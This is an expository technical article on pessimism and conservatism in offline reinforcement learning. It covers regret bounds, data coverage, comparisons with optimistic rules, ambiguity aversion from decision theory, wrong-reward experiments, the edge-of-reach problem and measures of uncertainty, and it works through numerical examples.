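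$$\text{regret} = \underbrace{-\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]}_{\text{spurious correlation}} + \underbrace{\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_a \hat Q_h(s_h,a)\big(\pi^*_h(a\mid s_h) - \hat\pi_h(a\mid s_h)\big)\Big]}_{\text{optimization error}}$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and π* the best one. The optimization error is never positive if the learned policy always takes the action with the highest estimate. Intrinsic uncertainty depends on how badly the agent underestimates actions along the best policy's path.

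Spurious correlation is the optimizer's curse in this setting. If someone chose $\hat\pi$ without looking at the data, and the estimates were unbiased, it would be zero on average. But the agent uses the same data to estimate values and to choose the policy, so the policy tends towards actions whose values the data happen to overstate.

A valid penalty removes this part. If Γ is at least as large as the error in the estimated backup everywhere, subtracting it leaves no estimate above the true backup, so ι is never negative. ι can't exceed 2Γ, since the estimated backup may already have been too low by as much as Γ before the agent subtracted Γ. The regret is therefore at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path.

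The table shows the split for the three-action log, assuming that A's true mean is 0.50 and B's is 0.30. The pessimistic agent subtracts $1/\sqrt{n}$, so A scores 0.45 and C scores 0.25.

| C's true mean | Agent picks by | Choice | Spurious correlation | Intrinsic uncertainty | Optimization error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | highest mean | C | 0.35 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | highest lower bound | A | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
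| 0.75 | highest mean | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | highest lower bound | A | −0.05 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.25 |

The penalty saves the agent from a bad choice if C is worse than it looks, but causes the whole loss if C is as good as it looks. In the second case, the loss appears as intrinsic uncertainty because the best action is now the one with four trials. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can get rid of intrinsic uncertainty in general, but their proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that a pessimist's loss is unavoidable in every problem.

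### Why covering one good policy is enough

Removing spurious correlation helps in practice because the dataset no longer has to be informative about every policy. To prove this for a single decision, suppose each action's true value differs from its estimate by at most that action's penalty. An action's lower bound is its estimate minus its penalty, so the best action's true value is at most its lower bound plus twice its penalty. The agent chose the action with the highest lower bound, so the best action's lower bound is no higher than the chosen action's, which is no higher than the chosen action's true value. The agent therefore loses at most twice the penalty on the best action, regardless of the penalties on the other actions.

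The same argument works with any other action in place of the best one. If the dataset covers an action whose value is 0.02 below the best and whose penalty is 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.04, even if the best action never appears. A hospital's records can therefore be useful despite their gaps, as long as they cover one good way of treating patients. The agent doesn't need to know in advance which one.

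How much data this takes depends on the coverage ratio, which for a single decision is 1 divided by the share of trials that went to the best action. Chen and colleagues show that, with noise of standard deviation 1, the regret is with probability 1 − δ at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{C^{*}\log(4k/\delta)}{N}}$$

where C* is the coverage ratio, k the number of actions and N the total number of trials, provided N is at least $8C^*\log(2/\delta)$. With three actions and δ = 5%, getting this bound down to 0.1 takes about 17,500 trials if the behaviour policy chose the best action half the time. If it chose the best action once in 201 trials, it takes about 1.8 million.

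With many states and steps, the number of samples a pessimistic agent needs to come within ε of the best policy grows roughly as $S\,C^{*}/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$, where S is the number of states. An agent that can sample any action in any state, but must sample them all evenly, needs about $S\,k/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$. When the coverage ratio $C^{*}$ is near 1, the pessimistic agent needs about 1/k as much data, because none of its data goes to actions that a good policy never takes.

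Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that fits this account in *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on a small grid with data from a nearly optimal policy that sometimes acted at random. When random actions were rare, an agent that used lower bounds on reward did much better than one without pessimism. The difference narrowed as random actions became more common and the data covered more of the grid. They also note that a lower bound can be too low, because the guaranteed limit on regret grows with the distance between the bound and the true value.

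### When optimism does better

These arguments show that pessimism has good guarantees, but not that other rules have worse ones. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare the alternatives directly. They consider a single decision among k actions and score action i by

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is its observed mean and $n_i$ its number of trials. A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, a positive α makes it optimistic, and α = 0 makes it neutral.

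For fixed trial counts, an algorithm's worst case is its largest expected regret over all possible reward distributions. For any algorithm, this is at least some constant times $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the smallest count. For a rule with any α between $-\sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)}$ and $+\sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)}$, with a suitable δ, it is at most $12\sqrt{\log(k/\delta)/n_{\min}}$. So pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules are all minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, meaning that no algorithm has a much better worst case. The least-tried action sets the limit because it could be the best or the worst, and the worst case includes both possibilities.

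Suppose an agent knows A's mean exactly and has four trials of C, with noise of standard deviation 1. The table gives the largest expected regret across all cases where the two means differ by at most 1.

| Rule | If C is worse than A | If C is better than A |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic (α = −1) | 0.017 | 0.253 |
| Neutral (α = 0) | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Optimistic (α = 1) | 0.253 | 0.017 |

Pessimism and optimism are symmetric and have the same worst case. The neutral rule's worst case is about a third as large, but a result stated only up to constant factors doesn't show this difference.

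Jin and colleagues also prove that pessimism is minimax optimal for problems with linear features. This is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' result because the two use different standards. Jin and colleagues account for how well the data cover the best policy, while Xiao and colleagues hold the counts fixed and let any action be the best.

Xiao and colleagues prove that no algorithm learning from a fixed dataset can do nearly as well in every individual problem as the best reasonable algorithm for that problem, although such algorithms exist for agents that can explore. Their proof uses two problems with the same two actions, where the better action in one is the worse action in the other. A rule that slightly favours the first action does extremely well in one problem, and a rule that slightly favours the second does extremely well in the other. Any single rule fails to match at least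 one of these two, and the ratio of its regret to that rule's regret grows without limit as the dataset grows.

This ratio can be huge even when both regrets are negligible. With 100 trials of each action and true means of 1 and 0, the neutral rule picks the wrong action with probability about $8\times10^{-13}$. A rule that favours the right action by a tenth of a unit does so with probability about $4\times10^{-15}$. The neutral rule's regret is 200 times larger, but both regrets are too small to matter. The theorem rules out a universally best algorithm, but it gives little indication of how much the choice of algorithm matters in practice.

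Coverage matters much more. Suppose the log contains many trials of some actions and one trial of each of the others. Xiao and colleagues' bound on the pessimistic rule's regret then reduces to the gap between the best action and the best well-covered one. Their bound for the optimistic rule reduces to the gap between the best action and the worst poorly covered one, since that rule may choose any poorly covered action. The neutral rule has a good guarantee only if the log covers some good action and every action worse than it, and in that case the other two rules also do well.

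In simulations with 100 actions, the pessimistic rule did best when the behaviour policy mostly chose the best action, or the tenth best, and spread its other trials evenly. The optimistic rule did best when the policy rarely tried the best action, or any of the ten best, and spread its trials over the rest.

Optimism therefore has the better bound only if every well-covered action is worse than every poorly covered one. If the log covers m of the k actions, chosen at random, the probability that this happens is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose m actions from k. That is 1 in 2 when one of two actions is covered, and 1 in 252 when five of ten are. These probabilities compare bounds rather than actual regret, but in simulations the share of problems in which pessimism did best also quickly approached 1 as the number of actions grew.

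This is a good practical argument for pessimism, though it assumes that how well the data cover an action is unrelated to how good the action is. The argument is stronger if the people who produced the log tended to choose well, and weaker if the best actions are missing for a systematic reason, such as being too expensive or not yet existing when most of the data were collected.

Xiao and colleagues also find a standard that singles out pessimism. They divide the regret in each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value when it is already known which action is best. By this measure the pessimistic rule's regret stays within a factor of order $\sqrt{\log N}$, while for some sequences of datasets the regret of the optimistic and neutral rules exceeds any such limit. The difficulty is roughly $0.8/\sqrt{n}$ when the best action has n trials, or 0.04 for 400 trials and 0.4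 for four. A regret of 0.25 therefore counts about ten times as heavily when the best action has 400 trials as when it has four. The standard favours pessimism because it gives little weight to the problems in which pessimism does badly. Xiao and colleagues accordingly describe the result as a characterization of pessimism, which they say is beneficial when the data contain enough information to predict the best action's value.

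### An unseen action that is good

Pessimism is hardest to justify when the best action is missing from the log. A pessimistic agent will never choose that action, however much more data it gets on the others. Steier notes that when the coverage ratio is infinite, as it is here, no method can reliably improve without further assumptions. The remaining guarantee is only relative to the best well-covered action, which may be poor.

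Suppose the best known treatment cures 30% of patients, and an untried one could cure anywhere from none to all of them. An agent that judges each option by its worst possible value picks the known treatment. If it instead judges by the worst possible regret, meaning the shortfall from the best available option, it picks the untried one, because staying with the known treatment could forgo up to 70 percentage points, while switching could lose at most 30. So an agent that considers only worst cases may still choose the unfamiliar option, and the right choice depends on whether it should care about the outcome itself or about regret.

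An agent that chooses by average outcome needs an estimate of how good untried treatments tend to be. The log may help with that estimate. If doctors avoided the drug because they had seen it harm patients elsewhere, its absence from the log is evidence against it, but not if the drug came onto the market last month. A method that gives the drug a low value in both cases will be right about the first, but it doesn't account for why the drug is missing.

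### Is the penalty a belief or an attitude?

A low score for an unfamiliar action could reflect a belief that such actions are usually bad, or a dislike of choosing without knowing the odds. Economists have studied the difference for decades, mostly through a thought experiment Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, describe a version with an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays 10 if it wins.

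| Bet wins if the ball is | Lowest chance of winning | Highest chance of winning | Worst-case expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3.33 |
| Red | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 1/3 | 1 | 3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 6.67 |

Ellsberg argued that a rational person might prefer to bet on black over red, and also on "red or yellow" over "black or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both preferences. The first requires black to be more likely than red, and the second requires the opposite, since yellow wins in both of its bets. Economists call this pattern ambiguity aversion. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) review the many experiments and models that followed.

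The same test shows whether a low value estimate can be a belief. If an agent believed that action C usually fails, it would bet on C failing. In the three-action log, C's success rate has a lower bound of 0.25 and an upper bound of 1, so a pessimist values a bet on C succeeding at 0.25 and a bet on C failing at 0. These values add up to 0.25, but probabilities of success and failure must add up to 1. For A, which has 400 trials, the two values add up to 0.90. So the pessimist's scores are not beliefs about how good the actions are, and the shortfall from 1 is largest where there is the least data.

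Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) gave these preferences a formal basis with the maxmin rule. The person considers a whole set of probability distributions, works out each option's expected payoff under every one of them, and ranks the options by the lowest result, as in the table's last column. For an agent that learns a policy, the set contains the environments that remain plausible given the data:

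$$\max_\pi\; \min_{M\in\mathcal M}\; V^{\pi}_M$$

where $\mathcal M$ is the set of environments and $V^{\pi}_M$ is the value of policy π in environment M. If there is a single decision and the data give a separate interval for each action, this amounts to choosing the highest lower bound. It can be less cautious when the unknowns are connected. In the urn, red and yellow each have a worst-case payoff of 0, but a bet on both has a worst case of 6.67, because every ball that isn't black or red must be yellow. An algorithm that subtracts a separate penalty for each unknown misses such connections.

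The maxmin rule doesn't fully separate belief from attitude. A wide set could belong to someone who knows very little or to someone who knows more but insists on guarding against remote possibilities. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separate the two. They score an option f by

$$V(f) = \sum_{P} \mu(P)\;\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]\big)$$

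u is the ordinary utility of an outcome, μ(P) is the probability the person gives to P being the true distribution, and φ describes their attitude to not knowing which distribution is true. If φ is linear, the person considers only the average expected utility over the possible distributions. If φ is concave, like the square root, the person dislikes options whose expected utility varies with P.

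Suppose C's success rate is either 0.2 or 0.8, and A's is known to be 0.5. The table gives the known success rate that would be exactly as attractive as C, for two beliefs and four attitudes.

| Chance that C's rate is 0.8 | φ(x) = x | φ(x) = √x | φ(x) = −1/x | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

New evidence about C moves the agent down the table, while greater caution moves it to the right. With a square root, the agent rejects C in the first row and accepts it in the second. The maxmin score is 0.20 in both rows because it does not depend on which rate is more likely.

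A penalty of $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$ similarly combines two factors. The $1/\sqrt{n}$ reflects the agent's uncertainty, which only data should change, and $\alpha$ reflects how cautious the designer wants the agent to be. Once an algorithm has merged the two into a value, nobody can make the agent less cautious without first recovering the uncertainty.

### Odd choices about information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that ambiguity aversion isn't rational, because it leads to choices that people would be embarrassed to defend. Suppose a bet on the urn pays 10 if the ball is yellow, and the person may also name black or red as a second winning colour. Under the maxmin rule, the best plan is to name red, which gives a worst-case expected payoff of 6.67.

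Now suppose the person first learns whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the chance that it is black is between 1/3 and 1, and the chance that it is red is between 0 and 2/3. The maxmin rule now favours black, so the person ends up with a bet on black or yellow, which had a worst case of only 3.33 at the start. Someone who foresaw this would pay up to 3.33 not to receive the information, but someone who didn't could pay a small fee for the chance to name red, then switch to black and end up with a bet that was available without the fee.

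Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's choices as a sensible habit misapplied. In ordinary life, a person who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged them, so suspicion is wise, but nobody has rigged Ellsberg's urn. An agent that maximises over estimates falls between these cases. Nobody is working against it, but its search selects the options whose estimates are too high, so some suspicion is warranted. That suspicion corrects a statistical bias and doesn't require any dislike of the unknown.

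In one of several replies from defenders of ambiguity aversion, Hanany and Klibanoff propose that people update their set of distributions in whatever way makes them stick to their original plan. In the urn example, they would discard every distribution that gives red a chance below 1/6, after which naming red is as good as naming black. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that two people with the same initial views and the same information could then end up with different beliefs, only because they had made different plans.

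In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi accepts that an ambiguity-averse person may turn down free information but sees this as a reasonable trade-off. Such a person values both information and the ability to commit to a plan, and sometimes values commitment more. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think this person differs from a smoker who throws away cigarettes, because the smoker has to cope with a physical craving, whereas the ambiguity-averse person could adopt a different way of reasoning.

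Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, question the alternative of going by averages, which requires a prior. Without information, any choice of prior is arbitrary. They argue that it can be more rational to admit this than to act on made-up probabilities, even if some consistency is lost. For example, a prior that puts the untried treatment's average cure rate at 50% favours it over the known one, a prior that puts it at 20% does not, and the hospital's records support neither prior.

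The odd choices all involve information that arrives between a plan and a later decision. An agent that uses a fixed log to choose one action and then stops never faces them, so the objection to pessimism is weak in that case. The objection is stronger for a policy that acts over many steps, because the policy observes the results of its early actions even after training has ended.

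## Do learned conservative values reflect reward or familiarity?

When values are stored in a small table, a designer can work out how much of a low value comes from poor rewards and how much from the penalty. This isn't possible with a neural network, but an experimenter can keep the dataset fixed, replace its rewards with meaningless ones, and see whether the agent still behaves well. If it does, the rewards cannot be the reason for its good behavior.

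### Training on wrong rewards

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reported an experiment with about 16,000 trained agents. The researchers made three copies of each dataset and changed the rewards to zero in the first, random values between 0 and 1 in the second, and the true rewards with their signs flipped in the third. They trained agents on each copy and scored them by the true reward.

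They compared five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic and judge a policy by low value estimates that still fit the data. CQL pushes down the values of actions that are rare in the data. IQL has no explicit penalty but learns only from logged actions. The Decision Transformer predicts the next action in a logged sequence, given a target return. Its scores barely changed with the reward, but this is little evidence about conservative values because the algorithm does not use pessimism.

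The D4RL part of the study used three simulated robots (hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah) with five datasets each, ranging from random to expert behaviour. The true reward for the hopper favours staying upright and moving forward, so the negated reward penalises both. ATAC nevertheless scored 91.5 when trained on negated rewards from the hopper's medium-quality dataset, compared with 84.8 when trained on the true ones. An expert scores about 100. The hopper trained on negated rewards stayed upright for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the data.

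Each algorithm has 45 wrong-reward cases, three per dataset. The table compares the average scores with those of behaviour cloning, which imitates the logged actions and ignores rewards.

| Algorithm | At least 5 points above cloning | Within 5 points | At least 5 points below |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 17 | 22 | 6 |
| PSPI | 16 | 23 | 6 |
| IQL | 5 | 23 | 17 |
| CQL | 4 | 23 | 18 |

Removing falls from the training data can explain most of CQL's failures with wrong rewards. Before training on wrong rewards, the researchers removed the transitions in which the hopper or walker2d fell, because otherwise an agent could stay within the data by falling. When they removed the falls but kept the true rewards, CQL's score on the medium walker2d dataset dropped from 81.4 to 2.1, about the same as its 2.0 with zero rewards. Of CQL's 18 failures, 15 were on datasets where it also scored below 5 with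 the true rewards and the falls removed.

Removing the falls also helps explain why wrong rewards sometimes beat true ones. On the random hopper dataset, ATAC scored 5.6 with the original data and 22.6 with zero rewards. With true rewards and no falls, it scored 18.8, so most of the improvement came from removing the falls.

The researchers also tuned the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward type, choosing the setting with the best true score. Although they used new random seeds for the final results, this tuning required the true rewards. The results show that good settings exist, but a practitioner who had only the wrong rewards might not find them.

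The second group of tests used 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, such as opening a door or inserting a peg. Each dataset had 110 runs, ten by a scripted policy and 100 by the same policy with added noise. Averaged over the tasks, ATAC reached new goals 73% of the time with true rewards, 72% with zero rewards and 71% with negated ones. Cloning also reached 71%, so on average none of the rewards helped much. Results varied more on individual tasks. With negated rewards, ATAC inserted the peg 92% of the time, compared with 58% for cloning, but opened the drawer only 69% of the time, compared with 88%.

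### How pessimism becomes a constraint

The explanation the researchers give is that strong pessimism makes an agent try to stay within the data for as long as possible, which they call a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad\text{subject to}\quad V^{\pi}_{c} \le 0$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward in the dataset, right or wrong, and c is a cost of 1 for any state-action pair outside the data and 0 for any pair inside it. The agent still maximises reward, but only among policies that never leave the data. At least one good policy has to be able to do this, which is the single-policy coverage condition again.

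The proof considers all reward functions that match the dataset on logged pairs but can be as low as −R elsewhere. A pessimistic algorithm must do well under all of them. One of them heavily penalises each step outside the data, so a policy that does well under it must rarely leave the data.

How large R has to be depends on when the data run out. Suppose one policy stays within the data and earns −1 at every step. Another earns 1 at every step for T steps and then leaves for good, after which the algorithm assumes −R per step. The agent prefers to stay only if

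$$R > \frac{2}{\gamma^{T}} - 1$$

With γ = 0.99, R must exceed 1.2 for T = 10, 4.5 for T = 100 and about 303 for T = 500. Moderate pessimism can therefore override even the most misleading reward if the departure from the data is only a few steps away, but it has much less effect if the departure is hundreds of steps away.

Staying within the data is useful only if the data contain mostly sensible behaviour. To measure this, the researchers consider, among policies that stay within the data, those that are nearly best under some wrong reward, and find the most true value that any of them loses. If this loss is small, they say the data have a positive bias. Data from an optimal policy have it because the only way to stay within them is to behave optimally. Data in which bad episodes end early also have it, since the agent must avoid the bad behaviour to keep going.

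Many real datasets have early endings of this kind, such as when an operator stops a robot before it breaks something or a recording ends because a task failed. In the Meta-World tests, however, the researchers created the bias by marking success as a final state in which the agent could stay forever. With the benchmark's usual fixed length of 500 steps, successful and failed runs would have been equally long.

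### The key and the lava

A small grid world illustrates the mechanism. An agent on a 5-by-5 grid can move forward, turn left or turn right, and has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. It earns 1 for the key, −1 for lava and −0.01 for each other action until it reaches the key. In 100 of the dataset's 500 episodes, the agent takes the best route to the key and stays there until time runs out, while in the other 400 it walks into the lava and the recording stops.

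Behaviour cloning copies the most common action, walks into the lava and earns −1.19. Jin and colleagues' pessimistic value iteration reaches the key and earns 0.92, the best possible return, whether it is given true, zero, random or negated rewards.

The log contains no action after the agent touches the lava, so the algorithm assigns that state a value below the lowest possible return. With zero rewards and no count-based penalty, this value is −1. Backups carry it to the earlier steps of the lava route, while the route to the key, which is recorded to the end, is worth 0. The algorithm therefore avoids the lava without any information that lava is bad.

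Where the two routes divide, the route into the lava is more familiar, with 400 trials against 100, so a count-based penalty would favour it. The agent avoids it because the data stop soon afterwards. The familiarity that matters is therefore how long a policy can stay within the data, which the trial count of the next action does not measure. The count penalty was not needed in this grid because every action has a fixed outcome.

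The effect could fail in the same example if the log also included episodes in which the agent wandered safely for all 20 steps. The agent would then have no reason to prefer the key under zero rewards, and would have a reason to avoid it under negated rewards.

### Where reward still matters

In the D4RL experiments, reward mattered most when the data contained several ways to survive. Every halfcheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, however well the robot runs. The medium-replay datasets contain behaviour from many policies. The table gives ATAC's scores on three datasets.

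| Dataset | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 | 53.3 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 | 26.7 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 67.9 |

The last row is the best evidence that conservative values still reflect reward among familiar actions. The dataset contains both mediocre and expert running, so an agent can run at either level without leaving the data. An agent trained with the true rewards learned to run nearly as well as the expert, while one trained with negated rewards did worse than cloning. A low value is therefore more likely to mean that an action is poor if the action is in such a dataset than if it is outside the data.

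The researchers estimate how favourable a dataset is by dividing the best achievable score by the gap between it and the worst score under the three wrong rewards. With a best score of 100, this ratio is about 12 for ATAC on the medium hopper data and 1.7 on the medium-expert halfcheetah data. They recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine check, because a high benchmark score may reflect the dataset rather than the algorithm's ability to maximise reward. They warn that more varied data can make an agent worse when its rewards are poor, because the agent then has more ways to behave badly.

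Familiarity can stand in for safety if the data contain only safe behaviour. In a further test, the researchers deleted every transition with a safety cost from 16 simulated driving and navigation datasets and trained ATAC on the rest. It stayed within the cost limit in nine tasks, compared with seven for the best specialised safe-learning algorithm on each task, though the limits differed somewhat. But in the four tasks that involved circling, ATAC's cost was about three to six times the limit despite the safe training data, perhaps because a safe policy is hard to learn from these datasets.

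Data can also be biased against what the user wants. Correct rewards may not help in that case, because a strongly pessimistic agent will not choose a good action that is missing from the data. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of racial and gender bias. If the data contain only biased decisions, relabelling the rewards cannot easily correct the bias.

### Later tests with learned rewards

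The result matters for researchers who train a reward model on human judgements, because they often test the model by training an agent on its rewards. If almost any reward produces a good agent, the test reveals little about the model. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used the simulators Meta-World and DeepMind Control to build new datasets on which an agent could not easily succeed just by staying within the data.

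Reward quality made a large difference on these datasets. In a button-pressing task, IQL succeeded 88% of the time with true rewards but only 10% of the time with rewards that a standard method had learned from 500 human-style comparisons. With rewards from Choi and colleagues' method, which ranks whole lists of runs, it succeeded 67% of the time. IQL was also one of the algorithms in the 2023 study, so its insensitivity to reward in some of that study's tests came partly from the datasets.

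Emerson, James and colleagues (2025) also tested learned rewards that were partly wrong, in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*. They trained agents to dose insulin for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, using rewards learned from labelled records, and report that their results hold up when the labels contain errors.

Their method has a safeguard that could explain this. It first trains a policy with a standard measure of blood-glucose risk, and then penalises the final policy for departing from it:

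$$\big(\pi(s)-\pi_{\text{prior}}(s)\big)^2$$

The agent starts from a policy trained on correct information about risk and has to stay near it. Emerson and colleagues added this constraint to keep misguided feedback from making the policy dangerous. The robustness may therefore come from the constraint rather than from caution about unfamiliar actions.

### Do the values rank actions correctly?

A good policy does not guarantee accurate values. In *A Closer Look at Offline RL Agents* (2022), Fu, Wu and Boulet tested CQL, IQL, TD3+BC (which adds an imitation term to the policy's objective) and COMBO (a model-based relative of CQL) on nine D4RL datasets. Conservative values are low by design, so Fu and colleagues checked the order of the values rather than their size.

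The candidate actions in each test state came from adding noise to the four agents' choices. Each agent's value function ranked these candidates, and rank correlation measured how closely the ranking matched that of a nearly optimal agent trained by direct interaction. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

The 36 correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.16. On the medium halfcheetah data, COMBO performed best of the four agents with a correlation of 0.01, while TD3+BC performed worse with a correlation of 0.13. Among the four agents and a cloned policy, COMBO chose both the best action (in 41% of states) and the worst (in 33%) unusually often. Its frequent bad choices hurt its performance more in walker2d, where a bad action can end the episode.

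These correlations are very low, but they don't show that the values contain no information about reward. The reference values assume optimal behaviour after the action, whereas a learned value function normally estimates reward under the agent's own policy, so some differences are not errors. Many candidates were also noisy versions of the same action and may have had similar true values, so an agent could rank them almost at random and still distinguish running from stumbling.

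The result is therefore compatible with the halfcheetah experiment. Reward can determine which broad kind of familiar behaviour an agent learns, even if its values are unreliable for small changes in a single action. It would be risky to read a slightly lower value as evidence that one familiar action is worse than another. Fu and colleagues also found that the three model-free agents mostly chose actions on which an ensemble of learned models agreed, as expected if these algorithms keep their policies close to the data.

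### The edge-of-reach problem

An uncertainty penalty can improve performance for a reason its designers didn't intend. MOPO and similar methods penalise unfamiliar actions because their learned model of the environment may be wrong there. If model error were the only problem, a perfect model would make the penalty unnecessary. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and leaving everything else unchanged. All the model-uncertainty penalties then became zero, so the methods that rely on them became identical.

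| Dataset | Learned model, with penalty | True model, penalty zero |
|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

The learned-model scores are for MOBILE, a leading method of this type. With the perfect model, the score fell by more than 80% on five of the nine datasets. It fell less on the other hopper dataset and hardly changed on two of the three halfcheetah datasets.

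The cause is the length of the simulated runs. The theory behind these methods assumes that the agent practises on full episodes inside the model. In practice, designers start each run from a logged state and stop it after k steps to keep the model's errors from accumulating. Some states can be reached only at step k, whatever the agent does. Sims and colleagues call them edge-of-reach states.

The agent never acts from such a state during training, so no backup corrects the state's value. But the backup for the step leading to it uses that value as a target. If the network overestimates the value, the error spreads backwards and the policy learns to move towards such states. In one benchmark test, the value estimates grew so large that only rewards of around 100 million could have justified them, while the rewards in the simulated runs stayed below 10.

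To confirm the cause, Sims and colleagues built a simple task in which a point moves around a plane. They used the true dynamics, but learning collapsed when they cut the runs from 30 steps to 10. The agent learned successfully when they corrected the values of only the edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states it met in training.

The paper's own method, RAVL, has no penalty for model uncertainty. It trains an ensemble of value networks and uses the smallest estimate in each backup, which lowers the value of edge-of-reach states because the networks' estimates differ there. With the true model, RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets.

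Existing penalties probably work partly because edge-of-reach states tend to be far from the data, where the learned models' predictions also disagree. Sims and colleagues found a positive correlation between those penalties and the disagreement among value networks. They conclude that the penalties mainly correct untrained values on D4RL, whose environments are easy to model accurately. They accept that model error may matter more elsewhere, so their result doesn't show that penalizing it is generally unnecessary.

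The distinction matters to anyone who uses a penalty to measure ignorance. A model can predict exactly where an action leads even if the value network has learned nothing about what to do there. The model's uncertainty is then zero, but the agent's value estimate may still be badly wrong.

Longer simulated runs offer another remedy. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, removed the penalties altogether and trained on runs that typically lasted 64 to 512 steps. The target for an action at the start of an H-step run is

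$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{j}\hat r_{j} \;+\; \gamma^{H}\,\hat Q_{\text{end}}$$

where $\hat r_j$ is the simulated reward j steps into the run and $\hat Q_{\text{end}}$ is the estimated value where it stops. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 at the end adds 95 to the target after 5 steps but only about 8 after 256. Short runs led to severe overestimation in their experiments, and long ones reduced it.

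Model errors build up over long simulated runs, so Ni and colleagues stop a run when the models in an ensemble disagree too much. They use uncertainty to decide how far to trust the simulation, and do not subtract a penalty from the value. Across 33 datasets, their method performed about as well as leading conservative algorithms, and it achieved the best known results on seven. It did best on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage.

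## Can ignorance be measured separately from value?

Ni and colleagues stop a simulated run when the agent's models disagree, which requires a measure of ignorance separate from the value estimate. Several such measures exist. They can show that the agent knows little about an action, but not whether the action is good.

### Two environments that fit the same data

Suppose a hospital has always used one treatment for a certain condition, and it cures 50% of patients. A second treatment would cure 90% of them in environment 1 and 10% in environment 2. The two environments are otherwise identical. Apart from the starting states, which are equally likely in both, the probability of a dataset D in environment M is

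$$P(D\mid M) = \prod_i \beta(a_i\mid s_i)\,P_M(r_i, s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)$$

where β is the behaviour policy and the product runs over the logged transitions. No logged transition involves the second treatment, so every factor is the same in both environments, and any algorithm that learns from D alone will behave identically in both. If it chooses the second treatment with probability p, its expected loss is 0.4(1 − p) in environment 1 and 0.4p in environment 2. These add up to 0.4, so one of them is at least 0.2, no matter how many records the hospital has. A Bayesian agent faces the same limit, since the data leave its initial odds between the two environments unchanged.

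Yin and colleagues give a similar example, a doctor who always uses one treatment for certain patients, and analyze the effect of such gaps in general. When the data have these gaps, their bound on the regret of pessimistic value iteration includes a term that does not shrink as data accumulate. The term adds up, over the steps of an episode, the probability that the best policy has already taken an action with no data. Suppose an episode has 10 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and the best policy has a 10% chance of taking an unseen action at step 3. The term is then 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, because the unseen action can affect the rewards at all eight steps from 3 to 10.

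The agent can still tell that it has no data on the second treatment. Ignorance is less clear-cut when the agent has data on similar actions. Suppose a drug cures 50% of patients at 10 mg and 60% at 20 mg, with thousands of patients at each dose and none at 15 mg. If the cure rate can change by at most 2 percentage points per mg, the rate at 15 mg must be between 50% and 60%. If it can change by 5 points per mg, the rate could be anywhere from 35% to 75%. The data rule out any limit below 1 point per mg but fit every higher one, so the agent's uncertainty about 15 mg depends on which limit it assumes.

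### Counts and variance

A visit count makes no assumption about similarity, so it treats an untried dose of 15 mg as completely unknown. It gives false confidence only if the designer has grouped unlike situations together. If a hospital puts all patients over 60 in one group, 400 trials in that group give a penalty of 0.05 for a patient aged 90, even if no patient in the log was over 75.

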